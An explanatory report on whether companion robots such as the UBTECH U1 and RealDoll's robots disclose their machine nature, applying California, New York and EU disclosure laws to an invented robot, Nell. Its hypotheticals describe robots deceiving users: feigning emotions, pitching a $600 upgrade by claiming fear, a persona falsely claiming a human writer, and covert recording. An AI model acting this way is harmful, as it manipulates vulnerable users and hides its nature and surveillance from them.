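# Whether robots can stay honest about being machines in intimate relationships

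## What a robot can be honest or dishonest about

A companion robot is a physical machine that a company designs or sells to keep a person company. The category includes care robots for older people, robotic pets, sex robots and the life-size humanoids that went on sale in 2026, which have soft artificial skin and speak using a large language model (the kind of AI that runs chatbots). People talk to these machines, touch them and in some cases treat them as partners. That raises the question of whether the machine gives them a true picture of what it is. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have begun to require certain machines, or the companies behind them, to tell people that they are dealing with AI. But there is more than one fact to tell, and that affects how much such a rule can achieve.

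### The robots on sale in 2026

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTECH launched the U1, a series of lifelike humanoids, in Shenzhen. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reported the sales pitch internationally. In AFP's video of the launch, *AI love you?*, Michael Tam, who runs UBTECH's consumer brand UWORLD, promises that the robot "will always be loyal to you, and will love you unconditionally". The company aims it at single people and the elderly. Li and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints, and prices from 119,800 yuan for a torso to 990,000 yuan (about $146,000) for the top model. UBTECH (2026) counted 13,361 orders by launch day. Sixth Tone's *China’s Lifelike Emotional Companion Bots Go on Sale*, published before the company had announced the full price, reported that buyers could order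 with only a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan (about $440).

The robot does less than the sales pitch suggests. The U1 Pro, the mid-range model at 169,800 yuan, cannot walk by itself or do housework, according to 中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026). In *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人*, the journalist 顾 (2026) found the speech in the launch broadcast fluent but the faces stiff, and quoted a viewer who thought the robot looked like a person from afar but clearly like a machine up close.

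Few people can have lived with a U1 for long, so any claim about what months with one do to a person is still a forecast. On 28 September, 杨 (2026) reported in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？* that UBTECH insisted deliveries had begun, while customer service at its online shop said the robot was still on presale. ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that in November the car dealer Yongda ordered 400 of the U1 Pro for demonstrations and customer service, with a plan to build up retail sales to consumers. 中财网 puts those 400 at 20 to 27% of the most that UBTECH can deliver in a year. That implies a maximum of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 robots a year, against more than 13,000 orders.

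RealDoll, an American maker of sex dolls, had 12 owners testing its next robots in October, when Fullerton (2026) interviewed its president, Sue Ennis, for *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries*. The robots will probably cost between $21,000 and $24,000. Each is a doll with a robotic head that blinks, turns and moves its lips as it talks. The same character, with the same memory, speaks through the doll and through a phone app. Owners will also be able to load the personality of a chatbot with which they already have a relationship.

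Other companion robots look nothing like a person. XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes An'an, a robot panda cub that comforts residents of a nursing home in Shenzhen. By contrast, TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* describes Moya, a highly lifelike humanoid with warm skin and cameras in its eyes. The Shanghai startup DroidUp planned to launch Moya in late 2026 for about $173,000.

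Intimacy with such machines can be emotional (confiding in the robot, taking comfort from it, growing attached), physical (holding, stroking, hugging) or sexual. An'an offers comfort and something to pat. RealDoll's robots offer all three kinds. UBTECH's position on the U1 is less clear. It sells the robot only to adults, and its founder, Zhou Jian, said in an interview cited by Sixth Tone that he does not want to "simply make a sex robot". humanoid.guide's *UBTech U1 humanoid companion targets seniors and singles* repeats a second-hand report that the company does not intend the U1 for intimate relationships for now. Buyers may have other uses in mind, and Chinese social media users were discussing "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends" within days of the launch.

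### Machine status, claimed inner life and hidden operation

People tend to anthropomorphize these robots, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to them. It takes very little to trigger this tendency. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a study of social robots and informed consent, cites research in which people ascribed agency and emotion to a moving stick. They do the same, with little prompting, to a talking machine with a face. Disclosure works against this tendency. It means telling a person, in words or by other signs, that they are dealing with a machine, so an exposed metal joint or a synthetic voice can disclose as well as a sentence can.

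Disclosure in this sense conveys machine status, the fact that the partner is a machine and not a person or an animal. This seems easy when the robot is in the same room, but it gets harder at a distance, in poor light, or with someone who has dementia. A robotic pet may also pass for an animal where no humanoid would pass for a person. UBTECH has announced plans to donate 100 customised U1 robots in 2026 that reproduce the faces and voices of "designated individuals". The intended recipients include children who grow up apart from a parent. If the designated individual is the absent parent, the child needs to understand that the robot is a machine and that it is not their parent.

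Claimed inner life is what a machine says or shows about having feelings, desires or a personal history. In an example from 谢 (2026), *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台*, a user complains of being scolded by the boss, and the AI replies that the user must feel wronged, although it has no such sense itself. A machine can also show this physically. The U1 is warm when hugged, and its sensors detect the user's heartbeat. RealDoll advertises robots with "boundaries", which refuse sex until the user has learned about consent. The purpose may be good, but a refusal is a display of will, and a user could reasonably read it that way. Manufacturers also make such claims on the machine's behalf, and Tam's promise of unconditional love is about as strong as such a claim can be.

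A robot can also be honest or dishonest about hidden operation, meaning what it does out of the user's sight, such as recording or following a remote person's commands. AFP's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) lists eye cameras, chest sensors and microphones on the U1. The robot needs no wake word, so it has to monitor its surroundings to determine when to speak. UBTECH says that it processes data locally first and gives users hardware controls over privacy. RealDoll's new heads have no cameras yet, though the company is developing them. Ennis told Fullerton that conversations stay on the user's device and that the company could read only a count of physical interactions. Both assurances come from the sellers, and Mozilla's *Realdoll X* (2021) put a privacy warning on the app for an earlier generation of RealDoll's robots.

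A robot can be honest about one of these matters and dishonest about another. It might tell its owner every morning that it is a machine, record the whole day, and say every evening that it missed them. A notice that reads "you are talking to an AI" discloses that the robot is a machine but doesn't address the recording or the claim to have missed someone.

### Danaher's three types of robotic deception

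In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher defines deception differently. On his definition, a robot deceives when it sends a signal, through speech, behaviour or appearance, that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, usually because it is false or misleading, and when this serves an ulterior end of the robot's or a third party's. The robot need not intend to deceive. Philosophers usually include intentions and beliefs in their accounts of deception, but Danaher leaves them out because a robot might mislead people about whether it has any.

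Danaher then sorts deception by what the signal is about. External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about their health to sell unnecessary treatment. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. For example, its eyes may seem to rest on someone although it cannot see. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. Danaher's example is a robot that politely averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording.

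A robot that falsely claims an inner life commits superficial state deception, and one that conceals its recording commits hidden state deception. Machine status fits less neatly, because a robot that passes for human both suggests a humanity it lacks and hides the machinery it has. Danaher mentions identity among the things a robot can signal about itself but gives it no type of its own. This report treats it separately because a robot can give a true and complete notice that it is a machine and still mislead its user about its inner life and its recording. External state deception can matter a great deal in a home, where a robot could falsely tell its owner that his friends have stopped caring about him, but it isn't about the robot itself, and Danaher sees little in it that is special to robots.

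Danaher's typology leaves open which of these things are wrong. He argues that superficial state deception is mostly not deception, and Nyholm (2023) describes a wider disagreement among ethicists over whether anthropomorphism leads to deception.

Danaher also proposes asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who does not exist. Similarly, when a robot sold as a partner says "stay a little longer", the words may come from a company that earns money from the time people spend with the robot.

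### An invented robot, and the five steps of a disclosure

One invented robot, Nell, makes these distinctions easier to test. Nell is a life-size humanoid for the home, with warm skin, a moving face and a woman's voice. It cannot walk, but it can turn its head, take a hand and return a hug. A language model produces its speech, and the company has instructed the model to play a persona, a character with a name and a personality. Nell's persona grew up by the sea, has a brother and dislikes mornings. Nell stores what its owner tells it and shares that memory with a phone app. Its microphones stay on all day. It has a camera in each eye and another in its chest, and a technician at the company can take over the voice remotely. The company charges a monthly fee and sells Nell as a partner. The owner is a 58-year-old man who lives alone, and his mother, whose memory is failing, visits on Sundays.

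Most details of this case have counterparts in the U1, Moya or RealDoll's robots. The chest camera and the remote technician were added so that the case fully covers hidden operation.

If the company wants the people around Nell to know that it is a machine, five things have to happen. The company or the robot has to deliver the disclosure, and each person has to notice it, believe it, remember it and take it into account in what they do. If nine in ten people passed each step, counting only those who had passed the one before, about 59 in a hundred (0.9⁵) would pass all five. Nine in ten is an arbitrary figure, but the example shows that a disclosure can do well at every step and still fail for about two people in five.

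Delivery fails most simply when the message goes to the wrong person. The owner ticked a box in the online shop, but his mother never saw it. The same will happen outside the home. UBTECH lists reception and hospitality work among the U1's uses, and a hotel guest will not have read the terms of sale. Software can also cause delivery to fail. If an owner loads an outside chatbot's personality into the body, as RealDoll plans to allow, the new persona may have no instruction to disclose that it is a machine, or may be instructed to insist that it is human.

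An owner can miss the company's notice if it doesn't get her attention. The company may put it in small grey type in the app, while the owner is looking at Nell's face. It may also bury the notice among the setup instructions, or speak it once, quietly, to a woman who is hard of hearing.

Whether people believe a robot's statements about itself depends on what it is claiming. Nell's owner can see the charging cable and doesn't doubt that Nell is a machine, but his mother may take "I am a machine" for a joke. If Nell adds that it has no feelings, the way its face brightens whenever he comes in can make this hard to believe. He may put the statement down to modesty, or to a legal formula that the company makes Nell recite. When the technician is speaking through Nell, the statement "you are talking to an AI" is false, and a person would be right not to believe it.

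The mother's memory of the notice fails outright, but a partial lapse can also cause trouble. The owner could repeat the notice if someone asked him, but it does not come to mind six months later, when he is telling Nell about his divorce at eleven at night. Over those months, his recollection of the notice has faded while Nell's record of him has grown. Reminders can help, with the robot or the app repeating the disclosure during or between conversations, but each one must again be delivered, noticed and believed.

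The last step is the hardest to judge. Berzuk and colleagues argue that even properly informed people may be unable to resist a bond with a robot, just as viewers grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. But a person who carries on as before may still have taken the disclosure into account. One owner may go on confiding in Nell because he has thought about the microphones and does not mind them, while another may do the same but would be horrified if he stopped to think. They differ in whether they would act otherwise with the microphones in mind, and nobody can tell that from their behaviour alone.

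## American bot and chatbot laws applied to a robot at home

Nell's company may tell people that Nell is a machine voluntarily or because a law requires it. In the United States, that would most likely be a state law. California has two that might apply to a robot at home. Its 2018 bot law is aimed at automated accounts that trick people into buying something or voting a certain way, and its 2025 law covers companion chatbots. New York also has a companion law. None of the three mentions robots, so whether they cover one depends on how they define their terms.

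### California's bot law, element by element

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids anyone to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if whoever uses the bot also aims to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. The law covers companies as well as individuals, so any defendant would be Nell's company.

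The law defines a bot as "an automated online account" whose actions or posts come entirely or almost entirely from something other than a person. The law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. Nell meets the automation requirement because a language model produces nearly everything it says, though it could fail to meet it if the technician spoke through it for much of the day. But "account" is a strange word for a body with a voice. The owner has his own account with the company, but Nell doesn't post from it. The persona in the phone app is closer to an online account.

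"Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, including a social network. Nell's voice in the kitchen doesn't appear on any of these, even if a remote server composes the words. The app may qualify because anyone can download it, although the company could argue that private conversations in it are not public-facing. The law might therefore cover a message Nell sends through the app but not the same words spoken aloud.

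Intent is a bigger obstacle. The company told the owner that he was buying a machine, so it is hard to argue that the company intends to mislead him about Nell's artificial identity. When Nell says that it missed him, it is claiming an inner life, and SB 1001 covers only machine status. His mother may believe that Nell is a woman, but her mistake isn't enough. Someone would have to show that the company meant her to make it, and did so for the sake of a sale or a vote, and an ordinary Sunday involves neither.

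The law also has a safe harbour that protects a company from liability if it discloses that its bot is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. One plain statement when the owner sets up the app would probably be enough for him, but it would not inform his mother. The law sets no interval for repeating the disclosure, so the company would not have to remind the owner six months later.

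SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows public prosecutors, and people who have lost money, to sue over business practices that break other laws.

### A robot that sells its owner an upgrade

Suppose that Nell listens to its owner talk about his divorce all evening, then tells him that it is afraid of forgetting what he said and that a $600 memory upgrade would let it keep everything. He knows Nell is a machine, but the pitch persuades him to buy the upgrade. The exchange now involves a purchase and, arguably, deception about the content of the communication, because Nell isn't afraid of anything. SB 1001 still doesn't cover the pitch, because Nell makes it aloud in a living room and nobody has tried to hide that Nell is a machine.

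His lawyer could argue that having no feelings is part of an "artificial identity", so a claim to be afraid misleads him about that identity. The wording of the safe harbour counts against this argument, because a company escapes liability by disclosing that the bot "is a bot", and Nell's company has done that. If the legislature had meant the law to cover false claims of emotion, it would be odd for a notice that doesn't mention emotion to excuse them.

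A different lie would bring the company much closer to a violation. Suppose the persona writes in the app that a real woman at the company composes its messages and will lose her job unless the owner upgrades. If the company instructed the persona to tell this story, it intended to mislead him about the bot's identity to make a sale. An earlier notice on a setup screen might not protect the company, because it is hard to call a disclosure clear when the bot later contradicts it. But a language model can also generate such a story without instruction. SB 1001 requires intent from the person using the bot, and in that case there may not have been anyone who intended to mislead the owner.

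Some other states regulate commercial chatbots more generally. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes a growing number of laws requiring companies to tell consumers in one-to-one conversations that they are not communicating with humans. The laws differ in which commercial settings they cover and in when and how companies must give the notice. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* names Utah, Colorado and Maine, along with California, among the states that have enacted or amended chatbot disclosure rules. Such a notice would only repeat what the man with the $600 upgrade already knows. General laws against deceptive selling may help him more, because they aren't limited to lies about being human.

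The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have made the state's bot law much wider. It would have dropped the requirement of a sale or vote and extended "bot" from accounts to applications, as long as a reasonable person could believe the bot was human. Anyone using such a bot would have had to make sure it disclosed itself at first contact and answered truthfully when people asked whether it was a bot or a human. That would have outlawed false denial, in which a machine says it is human in reply to a sincere question (one from somebody who wants the true answer, not a line in a role-play). Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it went no further. In the 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the prohibition still has its 2018 wording, and the history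 note to the definitions section lists no later amendment.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, fits Nell far better. It applies to a "companion chatbot", which is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The definition also mentions anthropomorphic features and the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Nell does all of this. A system doesn't need a screen, an account or an intention to deceive to qualify, but it must use language, so a robotic pet that only purrs and nuzzles is excluded.

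The legislature considered physical devices, because it excluded some of them. The law does not apply to a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface and acts as a voice-activated assistant. The device must also not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. This exempts a smart speaker that sets timers. Nell fails both conditions, as would any robot sold as a partner. Because the exclusions are narrow, the law firm ZwillGen concludes that the law applies to any system capable of serving social or emotional needs. A separate exclusion covers bots that a business uses only for customer service. If a Californian car dealer bought U1s only for that purpose, as Yongda plans to in China, SB 243 would not apply to them.

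It is not entirely clear who owes the duties. They fall on an "operator", a person who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available. A platform is anything that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots. Nell's company runs servers, an app and a subscription, so it is an operator on any reading. But a company that sold a robot in a single transaction, with the model running inside the body and no outside connection, could argue that it had sold a product and did not operate a platform.

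A toy law that California passed in September 2026 weakens that argument. It is in the same chapter of the code, uses the same definition and bans toys that include a companion chatbot, so the legislature assumed that a physical product can contain one. The toy industry had read the definition the same way. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* described another of that year's bills as covering "products containing AI companion chatbots across all sectors". SB 243 is best read as covering a talking companion robot, though it is doubtful whether it covers an unconnected one.

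Even when the law covers a chatbot, the operator must tell an adult that it is "artificially generated and not human" only if a reasonable person interacting with it would otherwise believe that it was human. The owner can see that Nell cannot walk and that it charges from a cable. A reasonable person in his place would not think it was human, so the company probably doesn't have to notify him. (The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception where the AI nature of an interaction is obvious.) His mother is in a worse position because her memory is failing and the test is based on a reasonable person. A court might take more account of her condition if the company marketed Nell for people with dementia, but the law's text doesn't guarantee this.

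The same character can also trigger the notice requirement in one setting and not in another. If Nell's persona calls the mother through the app, a reasonable person could easily mistake the voice for a human woman's, and the company would have to give notice on the call. When the same voice comes from the robot across the table, the company may not have to. As robot bodies become more lifelike, more of them should meet the condition. The U1, which is convincing only from afar, may already be close to meeting it.

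Unlike the bot law, SB 243 has a clear means of enforcement. A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An owner who knew that Nell was a machine would struggle to show that a missing notice had injured him. Someone who sent money to a voice on the phone without knowing it was a machine would have a better case.

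### New York's notice at the start and every three hours

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, about two months before California's, and *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (Bacal, 2025) describes it as the first state law of its kind. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. A system must do all three. California's definition has no such list, so *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) considers it slightly broader.

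Nell qualifies as an AI companion because it remembers past conversations, asks its owner unprompted whether he is still sad about the divorce, and talks mostly about him. If the company stopped Nell from asking such unprompted questions about feelings, it could argue that Nell no longer qualified, even though the robot's body, voice and affection had not changed.

Section 1700 neither includes nor excludes physical devices, but parts of it fit robots fairly well. The law applies to anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user, and a company that sells a robot provides one even if it runs no online service. The definition also covers systems that recognise emotion from facial movements, gait or physiological signals. A robot with eye cameras has more access to a person's gait than a phone app usually does, and the U1 already detects the heartbeat of the person hugging it.

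New York's notice rule is much simpler than California's. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell the user, in speech or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The rule has no exception for machines that nobody would mistake for a person, so the company must notify the owner as well as his mother. If he talks to Nell for two hours in the morning and two in the evening, he will get the notice once. If a single conversation lasts 16 hours, he will get it six times, at the start and then after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 hours.

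Interactions with a robot are harder to count than interactions with an app, which has sessions that open and close. Nell sits in the room all day with its microphones on, says something when its owner walks past and then goes quiet for 40 minutes. The statute doesn't specify whether that is one continuing interaction or a dozen short ones. The mother is arguably also a user when she chats with Nell on Sunday, which would entitle her to her own notice. The company might reply that it gave the day's notice at breakfast, before she arrived.

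The prescribed message can be false. When the technician takes over Nell's voice, the owner is communicating with a human, and a robot that kept repeating the scheduled message would hide that. Recording is a separate issue. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can satisfy every disclosure requirement in SB 243 and still face a class action under wiretap law if its chatbot records people without consent. Nell's microphones pick up the mother every week, and nobody has asked for her consent.

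### Stricter rules for children, and a ban on AI toys

Legislators require much more than disclosure of machine status when the user is a child. Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a package of child safety laws, one of which will soon delete this rule. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces that law in full.

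SB 1119 replaces the three-hour interval with a notice, in language suited to a child, that the operator must reinforce "periodically during extended interactions". It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, and from expressing romantic interest in the child. The chatbot must not solicit purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", which is the kind of sales pitch Nell makes. That protection would cover a 15-year-old but not the 58-year-old owner. The new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion of the three-hour interval has no date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January under California's usual rule. On the text of these two laws, children in California will have no guaranteed reminder for six months.

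New York's governor signed a comparable law on 28 October, according to the Associated Press (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits a list of "unsafe" features for minors, including outputs suggesting that the companion is human, alive or experiences human emotions, and deception about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". It covers systems that communicate "via writing or sound", which includes a robot's speech. It is less clear whether a face that lights up when a child comes home is also an "output" suggesting emotion, but the wording seems to cover it if the model controls the face. The policy analyst Justine Gluck calls the prohibitions broadly worded and partly undefined (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000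 per violation.

Both laws will also affect adults. In New York, an operator may provide the prohibited features only after confirming by an approved method that the user is not a minor. California's SB 1119 lets operators either determine users' ages or apply most of the child protections to everybody. A company that sells a robot as a partner will therefore have to verify ages or remove the romantic features. Age verification is manageable for an app with one login, but a robot talks to whoever is in the room, and checking the owner's age does not cover a visiting grandchild.

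Until 2031, California bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Under this law, a toy is any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for children under 16 to play with. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 867* (2026), describes tests in which a talking teddy bear told researchers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual kinks with them. It mentions robots and dolls among the toys already on sale. The Civil Justice Association of California objected that the definition of "toy" could cover products that nobody regards as toys. The legislature then lowered the age limit from 18 to 16 before passing the bill.

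Nell is not a toy under this definition, since the company sells it to adults and not for play. UBTECH's planned donation of customised robots to children would be a closer case in California. UBTECH could argue that such a robot is for comfort, not play. The ban covers making, selling and exchanging toys, but the text doesn't mention giving them away.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

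| Law | Status | Trigger | Wording | Interval | Physical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | In force since July 2019, unamended | Intent to mislead online, for a sale or vote | It is a bot | None | Speech from a robot at home probably falls outside |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A reasonable person would think it human, or the user is a known minor | "Artificially generated and not human" | Every 3 hours, known minors only; SB 1119 deletes this | Excludes simple voice assistants; probably covers talking companion robots |
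| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 2027 | The user is a child | The child is interacting with AI | "Periodically" | Same definition as SB 243 |
| California SB 867 | Signed; should take effect January 2027, expires January 2031 | A toy includes a companion chatbot | None (a ban) | None | Toys for children under 16 |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Any interaction with an AI companion | "Not communicating with a human" | At the start (at most daily), then every 3 hours | Not mentioned; a robot can meet the definition |
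| New York S. 9051-B | Signed; in force January 2027 | The user is a minor, or the operator has not checked | None (bans claims to be human, alive or emotional) | None | Not mentioned; covers speech |
| Federal chatbot bills | Pending | No duty yet | No duty yet | No duty yet | No duty yet |

*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. LaCasse reports that Hawaii had become the twelfth by July. Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and adds safety protocols for minors, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Orrick also lists a Tennessee law, in force since July, that forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health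 professionals. A care robot that disclosed it was a machine could still break this law by claiming to be a licensed therapist.

Congress has produced much less. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan note in their May 2026 slides, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, that members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them on chatbots, but very few had become law. There was still no federal rule in late October, when New York's governor signed the law for minors. The federal government has meanwhile pressured the states. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Baker Botts report that in February the White House told Utah's legislators their AI transparency bill was "unfixable". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Nell's company would have to follow the state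 laws unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

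## European and Chinese rules that name robots

American courts will have to decide whether laws written for chatbots apply to robots in the home, but officials in Europe and China have already named robots explicitly. The European Commission did so in July 2026, in guidance on a disclosure duty that took effect about two weeks later. Two Chinese ministries followed on 30 November and 2 December.

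### Who has to tell whom in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI. Under Article 50(5), this information must be clear and distinguishable, meet the EU's accessibility rules and reach people no later than their first interaction. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July and numbered C(2026) 5054. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, so a company could contest the Commission's reading.

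A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or brand. UBTECH, though based in Shenzhen, would have the duty if it sold the U1 in Munich. Nell's company would have it even if another firm supplied the language model, because the Commission places the duty on whoever provides the finished system and only encourages model makers to help. The duty covers the system as the provider sold it. If an owner loaded an outside chatbot personality that claimed to be human, the maker of the body might argue that this was no longer its system, but that argument would be weak if the company had advertised the ability to load outside personalities.

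The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so Nell's owner has no duty to tell his mother what Nell is. The company must still make sure she finds out. The Commission counts each new person's first interaction separately and says at least one notice should come at the start of a session. The mother is therefore entitled to her own notice on Sunday, even if Nell already gave one at breakfast. New York's law leaves that point open. The start of a physical interaction also counts, so the notice could be due when she takes Nell's hand, before either of them has spoken.

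Nell would have to watch the room more closely to detect every newcomer and give them a spoken notice in time. A printed badge on the robot's clothes needs no camera, but a blind visitor could not read it.

Robots sold before August must also comply. EU legislators gave existing systems extra time, until 2 December, only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

### Four conditions that most companion robots meet

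Article 50(1) applies when a system meets four conditions. It must be an AI system, which excludes devices that only run through fixed responses. The provider must intend it to interact, meaning that information or actions pass in both directions. The interaction must be direct, with no human relaying the output. The other party must be a natural person, not another machine.

The Commission lists humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems Article 50 covers. None of the conditions mentions language. The interaction can be physical, and the machine can start it. A robotic cat that learns when its owner likes to be nuzzled therefore falls under Article 50, although California's SB 243 excludes it because it cannot talk. A doll that plays one of 20 recorded phrases when squeezed would probably fall outside both.

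A company must disclose that Nell is an AI even if a human could step in. But because Article 50(1) concerns direct interaction with an AI system, it doesn't seem to require anyone to tell the owner when the technician has taken over Nell's voice. He would have to rely on data protection law to find out that a stranger was listening in his home.

The Commission expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying for somebody, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If Nell rang a pharmacy for its owner, it should tell the pharmacist both things. The guidelines do not discuss a companion that talks its owner into a $600 memory upgrade. Nell would arguably be acting for the company in that conversation, and by the same reasoning it should tell the owner so.

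### Notices, reminders and answers to questions

Providers can choose how to give the notice, but the Commission considers several methods insufficient on their own, including terms and conditions, manuals, watermarks that people cannot perceive, distinctive tones, and vague labels such as "assistant". A technical statement that the system uses a large language model is also insufficient if it doesn't explain what that means for the user. The box that Nell's owner ticked in the online shop would therefore not be sufficient notice even for him, and neither would a chime whenever Nell begins to speak. "Companion" is vague in the same way as "assistant", since people use both words for humans.

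The notice has to be explicit. Most people who see an exposed steel wrist will realise they are facing a machine. The Commission treats such visible machinery as a reason a notice may be unnecessary, but does not list it as a form of notice. It recommends combining text, sound and visual signs. For Nell, that could mean a spoken sentence at the start, a permanent mark near the face and a line at the top of the app. If the provider can foresee that children, older people or people with disabilities will be among the users, it must adapt the notice so that they understand it too.

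The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. In riskier contexts, it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary". These contexts include AI companions, because users may become attached or dependent. The Commission warns that people may stop noticing reminders that appear too often, and it sets no interval, whereas New York requires a reminder every three hours.

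The provider must also design the system to disclose its nature whenever somebody asks. A false denial would breach this requirement, and an evasive answer such as "I'm whoever you need me to be" could too. The wording does not distinguish a sincere question from a line in a role-play, so on a literal reading Nell would have to drop its persona for both.

A robot should also disclose that it is a machine, even if nobody has asked, when the conversation suggests that a person is likely to be confused. If the mother asks Nell how its brother is getting on, her question suggests that she believes the brother exists, and Nell should correct her. Her son could ask the same question as part of a fiction he has chosen, and he would need no correction. Nell would have to use the speaker and the context to tell the two situations apart.

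Article 50 itself doesn't mention reminders or questions. It requires that people be informed by the first interaction at the latest, so a company could argue that one clear notice is enough. In the Commission's favour, someone who sincerely asks whether Nell is human has evidently not been informed, as the Act requires. The case for regularly reminding an owner who has never been in doubt is weaker.

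### The obviousness exception applied to three machines

Article 50(1) requires no notice where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances and context of use, that they are interacting with an AI. The provider must show that this obviousness exception applies. The Commission recommends that the provider first work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target market, and how observant an average member of that audience is. The provider should then consider whether that person would find it obvious that the system is an AI. The exception covers only cases that leave almost no doubt. For physical machines, visible mechanical parts make the exception easier to claim, and a close resemblance to the natural equivalent makes it harder.

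The provider of a care robot with wheels, a bare metal arm, a screen for a face and a flat synthetic voice has a good claim to the exception if only trained staff use the robot. The claim is weaker if the voice is warm and natural, because seeing a metal arm doesn't tell a listener whether AI is producing the words. Doctors sometimes talk to patients through a screen mounted on wheels, so a patient could see every motor and still believe that a nurse down the corridor was speaking. If the hospital moved the robot to a dementia ward, the provider could hardly rely on the exception.

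Nell is harder to classify. Its charging cable shows that it is a machine, but the Commission treats a human-sounding voice and personalised conversation as making this less obvious, and Nell has both. The owner knows Nell is a machine, but the company also has to consider his visitors.

Suppose that 100 people meet a robot like Nell in a year. Ninety-five recognise it as an AI at once, and five, who have dementia or poor sight, do not. Under the guidelines, the exception does not apply where the consumers who can reach the system include vulnerable people for whom the interaction is less obvious. The company would therefore have to give all 100 people notice because of those five, though it might escape the duty if only the average person mattered. In California, the reasonable-person test in SB 243 would probably excuse the company on the same facts.

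Taken literally, this could abolish the exception for consumer products, because children and older people live in ordinary homes. The Commission's examples suggest a narrower rule. It exempts AI that only helps to operate a home appliance, even though older people use such appliances. It also exempts computer-controlled characters in single-player video games, provided that their AI nature is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. The exception therefore seems to apply even when some users are vulnerable, unless those users are likely to miss that they are dealing with AI.

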